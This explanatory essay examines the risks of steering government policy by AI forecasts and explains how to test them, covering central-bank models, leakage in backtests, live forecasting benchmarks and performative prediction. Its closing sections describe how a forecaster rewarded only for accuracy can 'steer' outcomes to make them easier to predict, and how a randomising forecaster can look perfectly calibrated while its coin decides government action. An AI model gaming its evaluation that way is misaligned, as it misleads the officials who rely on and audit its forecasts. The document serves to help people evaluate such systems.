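# The risks of steering government policy by AI forecasts, and how to test them

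## What AI policy forecasts are and why governments may be unable to check them

A policy forecast is a statement of what will happen if a government acts in a given way, or does nothing new, usually with a probability or a range attached. Finance ministries and central banks have made such forecasts for decades, using equations fitted to past data and a good deal of staff judgement. Some now also use artificial intelligence (AI): machine-learning models trained on economic statistics, and large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

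A forecast of how a tax cut will affect employment is harder to check than a weather forecast, which anyone can compare with the next day's weather. The government may cut the tax because of the forecast, and nobody can then observe employment in the same year without the cut. A system can therefore have an excellent record on similar questions without its forecasts of the tax cut's effect ever having been checked.

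In an invented example, a ministry serves 4 million people of working age and has money for one wage subsidy, a payment to employers who take on staff. An AI system forecasts that subsidy A would raise the employment rate by 1.0 percentage point (40,000 jobs) and subsidy B by 0.6 points (24,000 jobs). The minister wants to know whether to believe the 16,000-job difference.

### Four products under one name

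A supplier could sell this ministry at least four different things as forecasting, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another.

| Product | What the ministry would ask | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcast | What is the employment rate this month? | The official figure, some weeks later |
| Forecast | What will the rate be in a year? | The official figure in a year |
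| Conditional forecast for each option | What will the rate be in a year under subsidy A? Under B? | For the subsidy the ministry picks, the figure in a year; for the other, nothing direct |
| Simulation of a population | How would employers and jobseekers respond to A? | Surveys of, or trials with, real employers and jobseekers |

Nowcasts are needed because statistics arrive late. Second-quarter output, for example, is published only in the third quarter. Unlike a plain forecast, a conditional forecast takes some input as given, such as the path of energy prices. Economists call that input a conditioning assumption. *BISTRO* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes a model, also called BISTRO, that makes both plain and conditional forecasts. Given 20 years of past inflation, the model forecasts future inflation.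 If it is also given a future path for the oil price, it forecasts the inflation that would go with that path. BIS staff tried oil prices 3% below, 3% above and 9% above their actual level, and the 9% increase raised forecast inflation more than proportionally.

The BIS article warns against reading a conditional forecast as a statement about cause and effect. If the user fixes a higher path for the central bank's interest rate, BISTRO forecasts higher inflation. Central banks raise rates when inflation is high, so the two go together in the historical data, and the model extends the correlation. A governor who took the output as advice would cut rates to bring inflation down, which is roughly the opposite of what textbooks recommend. The wage subsidy forecasts could have the same problem. If past governments mostly paid subsidies like A during recoveries, some of the 40,000 jobs may be due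 to the recovery rather than the subsidy.

In a simulation, the developer creates a population of AI agents or personas meant to respond as real households or firms would, then presents them with the policy or survey question. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, stand in for respondents to the Bank of England's Inflation Attitudes Survey. They gave the model demographic traits and price information that matched those of the real respondents, then compared its answers with theirs.

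### Who uses which

In 2023, 70% of the countries in an index of digital government had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve the design and implementation of policy. The figures come from the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, which lists better forecasting among the hoped-for benefits of AI. They are three years old and do not separate forecasting from other policy work.

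*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the European Central Bank (ECB) has regularly used to prepare monetary policy since the end of 2022. The model is a quantile regression forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort past periods by indicators such as wages and firms' expected selling prices. It draws on 60 variables to find the past periods most like the present one, and gives a range for inflation based on the spread of what followed them. Staff then look at where the official projection falls within the model's range, from the 16th to the 84th percentile. A projection near the bottom of the range signals a risk that inflation will turn out higher than projected.

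In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range lay mostly or entirely above the official projection, and core inflation (which leaves out energy and food) came in 0.2 points above that projection. The bank has recently added the model to its nowcasting of output too. These uses are forecasting and nowcasting, and Arce and colleagues do not describe using the model to compare one interest-rate decision with another.

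Other central-bank work is closer to research. The BIS released BISTRO in March 2026 with scripts that let any central bank run it on its own data. In November, *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) introduced a research companion for central-bank economists. It consists of plain-text workflow files, a checked dictionary of standard economic models and a tested code library, all of which an off-the-shelf coding agent reads before it runs an analysis. *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally*, an October 2026 note by WanTing Xu and Diego Vilán in the Federal Reserve's staff research series *FEDS Notes*, presents evidence from language models alongside evidence from semi-structural models (economic models that mix theory with relationships estimated from data). The note does not show that the Federal Reserve uses a language model to help set interest rates.

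In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta is piloting Policy Atlas, a tool that finds and summarises evidence on what other countries have tried. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 50 officials have used it so far, 40 in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office. The tool is not one of the four products, though a hurried minister could easily mistake its summary for a forecast. One user in the health department said that it saved a lot of time in finding evidence but didn't save any in weighing it.

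The invented ministry wants to compare policy options, but the only example among these cases is an announcement. On 8 December 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority unveiled a simulator built on an OECD index of countries' AI progress. Its designer, Assaf Horowitz, said it answers the question "What would change if you made a different choice?" The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Innovation Authority unveils AI simulator for governments at OECD event* (2026) mentions no test of those answers.

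### The case for using them

Supporters of AI in policymaking ask what ministers would otherwise rely on. Drawing on her experience inside the British government, Gilbert (2026) writes in *How AI can transform policymaking* that policy often has only a weak connection to outcomes. More than once, she saw four men from the same school write a policy overnight in Downing Street to be announced the next morning. She writes that other policies take so long to have an effect, or have such diffuse effects, that nobody can tell whether they worked until the money is spent and everyone responsible has moved on, and that some policymakers like it that way. In April 2022, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", saying that soft language had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert could find no public polling on the question. Even a poor forecast,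 such as "a 60% chance that confidence rises by next spring", would have given people a specific claim to check.

Officials can also question a model more thoroughly than they could a human adviser. They can run it thousands of times, change one assumption at a time, reverse the order of the options, and record every answer with its date. A human expert who is asked the same question again remembers the previous answer and defends it.

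Both points are valid but limited. Gilbert's overnight policies are a low standard for comparison, and she acknowledges that a department at its best researches a policy for months, tests it against the evidence and estimates its cost. Rerunning a model usefully shows how much its answer depends on wording and assumptions, but not whether the answer is right. BISTRO, for example, would still link higher interest rates with higher inflation if it were run a thousand times.

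### Grading a forecast that gets an answer

Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

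Squaring makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The penalty she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected cost of 0.21, and a bolder report of 90% has an expected cost of 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The algebra treats q as fixed, so it holds only for a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome. That condition is harmless for rain and less so for governments.

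Calibration is a separate virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the events to which she gives 70%, about 70% happen. Someone who gives the long-run average every time may be perfectly calibrated and still be no use to anybody. Calibration also takes many outcomes to judge. The ECB's range, from the 16th to the 84th percentile, should contain the result 68% of the time. If the quarters are treated as independent, a correctly labelled range would contain at least two of the four quarterly results for 2025 about nine times in ten, and so would many incorrectly labelled ones. The signals that Arce and colleagues report for 2025 are encouraging, but a single year provides very little evidence about calibration.

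Waiting for more outcomes takes years, so developers run backtests, in which a model is supposed to forecast past events using only earlier information. But its training data may include the outcome or later commentary on it, a fault known as leakage. In its showcase example, BISTRO forecast the persistence of the American inflation surge of 2021–22 better than a simple benchmark did, although those years were in its training data. The BIS article acknowledges this and argues that the model had not memorised them, because the training data did not label the series as inflation and gave it in monthly rather than yearly changes. The developers also ran a more relevant test on 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24, which they had kept out of training.

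Users of a commercial chatbot cannot arrange such a gap, so they have to prompt the model to forecast as if from a past date. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation made this way with forecasts collected in real time, before the outcome was known. The backtested forecasts were about as accurate as existing benchmarks, while the real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. Leakage is the most obvious explanation, but whatever the cause, an official who had seen only the backtest would have overestimated how well ChatGPT forecasts inflation.

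### Why a policy forecast may resist checking

All these methods require an outcome that the forecast did not affect and a forecast that other people can examine, but a policy forecast may meet neither requirement.

Acting on a forecast can change what happens. If a central bank forecasts high inflation, raises interest rates and then sees inflation stay low, the forecast looks wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened without the increase. Researchers call a prediction that changes its own outcome a performative prediction. The effect can also make a forecast look better than it was. Horowitz says that private companies learned from the Israeli simulator that industry wanted more data centres, and that this contributed to four operators' plans to acquire 200,000 AI chips by 2030. If he is right, the simulator helped cause the investment that would later seem to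 confirm its results. The effect is unlikely to distort the ECB's forecasts for the current quarter much, since interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on prices. It could distort the wage-subsidy forecast, because employers who hear that a subsidy is coming may put off hiring until it arrives.

The ministry also cannot observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a policy it did not adopt. Suppose that it pays subsidy A and the employment rate rises by 0.7 points. If the rate would have fallen by 0.3 points with no subsidy, A added 1.0 point, exactly as forecast. If the rate would have risen by 0.3 points anyway, A added 0.4, which is less than the system forecast for B. No statistical office publishes counterfactual employment rates, and subsidy B has no outcome to measure because the ministry did not pay it. Nor will the ministry introduce a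 hundred wage subsidies, so it cannot check the system's calibration over a long run of similar cases.

Some results arrive too late to be useful, or cannot be separated from the effects of other factors. Gilbert gives the example of a 2014 British probation reform that paid contractors by results, although reoffending data takes two years to arrive and nobody can attribute it to a single provider. AI suppliers also replace their models every few months, so an assessment of a forecast that arrives after two years will probably apply to a system the ministry no longer uses.

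The last of the four obstacles is secrecy, the only one that a contract could remove. Anesti and colleagues could run a fair test because they knew that GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. Readers of the BIS article can discount the 2021–22 demonstration because the BIS disclosed what was in the training data. A ministry that buys forecasts from a closed commercial model may not know the cut-off date or contents of the training data, and if the supplier withdraws the model, the ministry cannot rerun the forecast it acted on. The ministry may also be the one withholding information. If the system draws on confidential tax or benefit records, an outside auditor may see the figure of 40,000 jobs but not how the system reached it.

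## Testing forecasting skill on questions that have answers

The ministry may never learn whether subsidy A created 16,000 more jobs than B would have, but it can ask the same system to forecast next quarter's employment rate or next month's inflation and check the forecasts against the actual figures. If the system does badly on those questions, there is little reason to trust it on subsidies. An auditor can test the system on past events (a backtest) or on events that have not happened yet (a live test). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls the live test the gold standard, but researchers mostly use backtests.

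### How the answers get into a backtest

The most familiar leak is through training data. Suppliers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has supposedly learned nothing, but they publish it to warn users about stale answers, and it doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a stated cutoff of October 2023. Paleka and colleagues asked it when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they changed its instructions to give a cutoff of November 2023, it produced the right date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. It is safest to test a model only on events after its release, or at least to leave a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

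Many forecasting systems also search the web, and the results can reveal later events even with a date filter. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned one page with a false date and another about how the Electoral College works. The second page may have been old, but it ranked highly only because of what happened at the US Capitol in January 2021.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose an auditor in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could have been confirmed by 2025 was "no". A model that knows the year of the test can infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of one set of backtest questions and at least 10% of another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports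 are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers scored over 80%. One of its questions asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

Data revisions also leak later information into economic backtests. Statistical offices revise output figures for years, so today's figure for 2019 is not the one a forecaster had in 2019. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time* (Rusnák, 2013) avoided this by testing its model on the data as they stood at each past date and allowing for the delay before each indicator was published, which was about 70 days for GDP.

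The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* shows how much can depend on leakage. In early 2025 the bank's staff asked two language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead from each quarter since the start of 2019. For each forecast, they told the models to assume they had no information from after that quarter. The table gives the root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives more weight to large misses, in percentage points.

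| Forecaster | Stable inflation (2020 to Q1 2021) | High inflation (Q2 2021 to Q1 2023) | Return to target (Q2 2023 to Q3 2024) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's core model | 0.79 | 8.41 | 0.50 | 5.48 |
| OpenAI o1 | 1.09 | 7.94 | 1.81 | 5.28 |
| Financial market analysts | 0.96 | 9.99 | 2.31 | 6.63 |
| Grok 2 | 0.50 | 9.05 | 3.45 | 6.19 |

Overall, o1 did best, and the bank's staff suggested that it could serve as an early indicator of rising inflation. But its lead over the core model comes entirely from the eight quarters of high inflation, and the core model was more accurate in both of the other periods. Hindsight would also have helped most in those eight quarters, because both language models date from 2024, when the inflation surge was already common knowledge. o1 can't have just recited the figures, because it still missed by about 8 points. But a vague memory that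 Czech inflation climbed steeply after 2021 would have been enough to raise its forecasts and produce the pattern the staff saw, with earlier warnings than the analysts gave but levels that were still badly wrong. The instruction to ignore later data doesn't rule this out, and the San Francisco Fed's comparison, in which ChatGPT's apparent skill largely vanished in real time, is a reason to suspect it.

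### Live results in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs seasons in which AI systems (bots) answer the same questions as a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, where 0 is a tie. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time. The summer results are therefore no reason to think that the professionals were better, though they don't prove that the two teams were equal.

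However, a ministry would buy one system, not the pooled forecast of the ten best. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. Picking the winner of a season is also risky, because some of its lead will be luck. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting the events of 2025 from September 2024, when many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain has a fair chance of ranking first, and a better chance than a system that averages over both results. An auditor can guard against this by asking for scores from several separate periods.

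Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot was in first place on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings are public. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won.

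The other main live test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its "dataset" questions apply a template to published statistics, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts, and its "market" questions come from prediction platforms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that training data cannot contaminate the results because nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer. The paper that introduced the test in 2024, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, reported that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026, the institute could no longer distinguish the best AI systems from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for its comparison of the top system, from the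 company Cassi AI, with superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

This comparison is less direct than the one at Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the newest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts everyone's scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this keeps comparing new AI systems with the same set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute also concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus reached a similar result with people and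 bots answering the same questions in the same season, so the best AI systems probably now match very good human forecasters on short-run questions.

The live test closest to a ministry's own work is a contest that the Czech National Bank has run since 2023, described in EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). The bank's economists and a random forest, which combines 1,000 simple models that each use a random part of the data, estimate the current quarter's GDP growth from the same data on the same day. The economists' average error is 0.21 percentage points and the random forest's is 0.22. The contest can have covered at most about fifteen quarters, so this difference could easily be luck. The economists also drew on all the bank's models and their own judgement. If those models included the random forest, the economists had seen its estimate before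 giving theirs, which would make similar average errors more likely.

### Which baselines to demand

Whether an error of 0.22 points is good depends on how hard the question was. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive when the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. An auditor should therefore ask for the system's score alongside those of a naive forecast, the existing official forecast and a panel of people, all on the same questions and dates.

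A naive forecast is a rule that costs nothing, such as "growth will be the same as last quarter". The system's skill is then the share of the naive forecast's error that it removes:

skill = 1 − (system's error ÷ naive forecast's error).

EconoTimes doesn't report the error of a naive forecast of Czech GDP, so the random forest and the economists, who nearly tied, could both be good forecasters or both mediocre. If the naive forecast missed by 0.44 points on average, the random forest would have cut that error by half. If it missed by 0.24 points, the random forest would have cut it by about 8%, and the economists by not much more.

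The natural benchmark for an AI system is the official forecast it would replace or supplement. An earlier Czech study by Arnoštová, Havrlant and colleagues compared six statistical models with a naive model and the central bank staff's forecasts. The staff were the most accurate one quarter ahead, but a model that condensed many monthly series into a few common factors was the best of the six overall up to three quarters ahead. Rusnák found that a statistical model was about as accurate as the bank's judgemental nowcasts between 2005 and 2012, so a tie between a machine and the bank's economists is not a new result. *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021) reported that a random forest outperformed both the finance ministry and the central bank one step ahead. The later live contest, in which a random forest only tied, deserves more weight, although the models and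 periods differ.

A system that only ties with the official forecast can still be valuable. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* (2016), the published version of Rusnák's study, found that combining the model's nowcasts with the bank's gave more accurate results than either did alone. A ministry could run the same test by checking whether combining its official forecast with the system's improves accuracy.

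When an AI forecaster is ranked against people, the result depends heavily on which people are included. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of evidence on AI forecasters, describes a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd against only the 54 most active people, which is below the middle. A supplier could truthfully advertise the top 3% result. A fairer test for a ministry would compare the AI with the ministry's own forecasting staff, given the same data and deadline.

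Where people bet on the outcome, the market price is a fourth baseline, and it is hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, examined market questions for which the forecasters had been given the current price. Of the 527 forecasters tested as of 11 August, 442 had scored worse than they would have by copying the price. Among 500 forecasters with no edge, about 25 would pass a 5% significance test by luck, and once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, no forecaster clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Paleka and colleagues recommend openly giving every system the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the system improves on it.

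An average score can also hide the skill that a ministry needs most. In an example from the same paper, half of the questions are coin-tosses and half concern rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin-tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events but moderate skill on the coin-tosses gets about 0.1, which is better. Recessions and bank failures are rare events, so an auditor should ask for separate scores on them.

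### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors are visible on the day of the forecast, because the probabilities contradict one another. Suppose that the ministry's system gives these answers about next year:

- inflation will exceed 3% (A): 50%
- unemployment will exceed 6% (B): 5%
- at least one of the two will happen (A or B): 60%

The rule for combining them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

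The last term can't be negative, so the probability of "A or B" can be at most 50% + 5% = 55%. It also can't be lower than the probability of A alone, so any answer from 50% to 55% would have been consistent. Since the answer was 60%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but we can't tell from this check which one.

The contradiction also makes the forecasts less accurate. If the auditor moves each number by a third of the 5-point excess, A becomes 51.7%, B 6.7% and "A or B" 58.3%. The three forecasts are then consistent, and their combined Brier score is better than before whatever happens next year. If neither event occurs, for example, the total penalty falls from 0.6125 to 0.6117. The gain is tiny, but the auditor can be sure of it without waiting a year.

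The same approach works for conditional forecasts, including forecasts for options that the ministry will never try. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that employment will rise if the ministry pays the subsidy and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast that employment will rise must lie between those figures, at a point that depends on the probability it gives to the subsidy being paid. An overall forecast of 75% would be inconsistent with the other two. An auditor can also check whether the system gives an event a higher chance of happening by June than by December, which can't be right, or reword a question and see how much the answer changes.

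In 2025 Paleka and colleagues wrote that language models were not very consistent. De Neufville wrote in August 2026 that forecasting agents now give probabilities that add up to 100%, so the simplest consistency checks may catch less. Passing these checks is also weak evidence of accuracy. A system that gave every subsidy a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would pass, and a supplier could add a step that adjusts any set of answers until they are consistent.

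### Longer horizons and unfamiliar conditions

All of these live results concern the near future. The Czech contest covers a quarter that has already begun. Metaculus's spring 2026 season covered events between January and May, and a typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Systems can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after they submit their forecasts. A wage subsidy, by contrast, could take years to have its full effect.

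Most evidence on how accuracy changes with the horizon comes from conventional economic models, and it suggests that forecasters ranked by accuracy at one horizon may rank differently at another. *Forecasting Czech GDP Using Mixed-Frequency Data Models*, which covers 2005 to 2014, found that the central bank's forecasts beat the statistical models at short horizons, but some of the models did as well or slightly better at longer ones. One plausible reason is that the bank's staff know things about the current quarter, such as a strike or a factory closure, that are little help in predicting the year after next. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate score at each horizon.

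Unfamiliar conditions can increase forecast errors more than a longer horizon does. In the Czech inflation test the horizon was always one year, yet every forecaster's error was between 7 and 18 times as large in the high-inflation quarters as in the stable ones. An auditor who had tested the same four forecasters only on the stable quarters would have reported errors of about 1 point or less, just before they missed by 8 to 10 points. The ECB has acknowledged a similar failure in the financial crisis, when most models, including those it then used for short-term forecasts, missed the timing and depth of the recession and then predicted too strong a recovery. One explanation at the time was that the relationships between economic variables had changed. A new policy can also change these relationships, sometimes deliberately.

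The public tests also contain few questions like those a ministry would ask. In a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, more than half concerned security and defence. Economics and business made up 14%, and most of those questions came from Yahoo! Finance. Unlike a Metaculus bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries, a ministry system's forecast about a subsidy may well affect the outcome, such as employment.

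The most relevant score would come from live forecasts made two or three years ahead, while governments were introducing new policies. No model released in 2026 can have such a score before 2028.

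## Finding out whether the forecast changes the outcome

An auditor can misjudge even a long record of live forecasts if people acted on them. A warning can look wrong because people heeded it and prevented the harm, or look right because it set off a panic that caused the harm. Before grading a policy forecast, the auditor needs to know whether it changed the outcome, and by how much.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

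*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented American bank that was solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spread. So many depositors believed the rumour and withdrew their savings that it came true. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. The prophet then cites events as proof that the prophecy was right from the start. A footnote covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. Researchers now usually call such forecasts self-defeating or self-negating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A patient with a high-risk score gets extra care after discharge and stays well, so the score looks wrong.

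Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem made it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, he believed that any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices, which depend on the prices suppliers expect. Simon studied elections, in which a published forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

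Their argument is easiest to follow with an election. Let F be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and let R(F) be the share she gets once voters have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if R(F) = F, and such a forecast is called a fixed point. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. Suppose the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Then, as F rises from 0% to 100%, the gap R(F) − F goes from positive or zero to negative or zero without skipping any value, so there must be a forecast where the gap is zero, and that forecast is still correct after voters react to it.

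The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know in full how people will react to the forecast, including how far they believe it, and that each degree of belief has a different fixed point. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

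Palacio-Vera's own model distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, from people who copy others, like depositors in a bank run. Among people who copy, a forecast can come true if everyone believes it, even when nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. In that case, a good record shows that the forecaster has authority, but it is only weak evidence of skill.

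### When no forecast can come true

The 1954 proof fails if the reaction is abrupt. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified pandemic as an example. The government imposes social distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. Many infections are certain without distancing and never happen with it. No forecast can therefore be correct, because one above 50% leads to distancing that prevents the infections, and one of 50% or lower leaves many infections certain.

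If the government instead tightened its measures gradually, so that the chance of many infections fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rose from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 50% would match the actual chance. An auditor should therefore look for thresholds in the rules that connect a forecast to action, such as a law that releases emergency funds when forecast unemployment passes 8%. Thousands of households, each with its own threshold, will react more smoothly as a group than one committee with a single threshold.

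Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by forecasting infections separately with and without distancing. They also mention pandemic forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, before new measures could have had much effect.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always be calibrated, however abrupt the reaction to the forecast, and that existing algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently. In the pandemic case, the forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between publishing 50% and slightly more. The government would act half of the time, so infections would be high after about half of these forecasts. The forecaster's record would look perfect, but the coin would determine whether the government imposed social distancing.

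Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts of this kind can be the least accurate ones available. Suppose the true probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. The coin-tossing forecaster is calibrated, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always said 0% would make the event's true probability 1% and have an expected squared error of 0.01. Calibration is therefore even weaker evidence of usefulness when people react to forecasts than it is for weather forecasts.

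### A central bank that acts on its forecast

Suppose that inflation will be 6% next year if the central bank does nothing new. The bank responds to the forecast, and its response lowers inflation by 0.8 points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 2%:

inflation = 6 − 0.8 × (forecast − 2).

The bank then acts on the forecast of 6% inflation, and inflation comes in at 2.8%. An auditor who compared the two numbers would record an error of 3.2 points, even though the forecast was exactly right about what inflation would have been if the bank had not acted, and the bank used it well.

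The forecast that comes true is the solution of F = 6 − 0.8 × (F − 2), which is 7.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 4.2%. A forecaster who published 4.2% would be right, but inflation would be 1.4 points higher than after the "failed" forecast of 6%. To get inflation down to exactly 2%, the bank would need a forecast of 7%, which is wrong both about inflation if the bank acts (2%) and about inflation if it doesn't (6%). The forecast that comes true also depends on how much the bank trusts the forecaster. If the bank gave the forecast half as much weight, so that each point above 2% lowered inflation by only 0.4 points, the answer would rise to about 4.9%.

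A developer who doesn't know how the bank responds might retrain the model on each result. In the table, the model's forecast for each year is the previous year's inflation. Inflation would be 6% every year if the bank did not act. The bank applies the same rule in reverse when the forecast is below 2%.

| Year | Forecast (response of 0.8) | Inflation | Forecast (response of 1.2) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
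| 1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 8.3% | −1.6% |

With a response of 0.8 points, each miss is 80% as large as the last, and the forecasts settle at 4.2%. With a response of 1.2 points, the fixed point is about 3.8%, but each miss is 20% larger than the last, so retraining moves the forecasts further from it. If the bank ignored forecasts below 2% instead of loosening policy, the swings would stop growing, but the forecasts would alternate between 6% and 1.2% forever.

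The problem is partly due to how the developer retrains the model. If the developer moved the forecast only halfway towards each result, it would go from 6% to 3.6% and then to 3.8%, even with the stronger response.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases for machine learning. Ordinary theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution is a function of the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people have reacted to that model. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

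PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is a data point and ℓ measures how badly the model predicts it. Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data that grade them.

A model can then be good in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model graded on the data that its own use would produce.

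A variant of one of their examples shows how these can differ. Suppose a jobseeker has a 60% chance of finding work, but employers see her published score, and each percentage point above 50% adds 0.2 points to her chance. A score of 62.5% is stable, because her chance is then 60 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 62.5%. But the score with the lowest expected squared error is about 66.7%, even though her chance is then 63.3%. The exaggerated score makes the outcome slightly more certain and so easier to predict, which reduces the expected error from 0.2344 to 0.2333. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call predicting the outcome better "learning" and making it easier to predict "steering". A ministry that pays its supplier only for accuracy rewards steering as well as learning.

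Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining settles down. Let ε be the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and let β limit how fast its slope can change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β,

and each round shrinks the remaining distance to at most εβ ÷ γ of what it was. In the inflation example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of the bank's response. The condition is therefore a response of less than 1 point per point, which 0.8 meets and 1.2 doesn't. For abrupt reactions like the pandemic threshold no value of ε is small enough, and in a similar example of theirs the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

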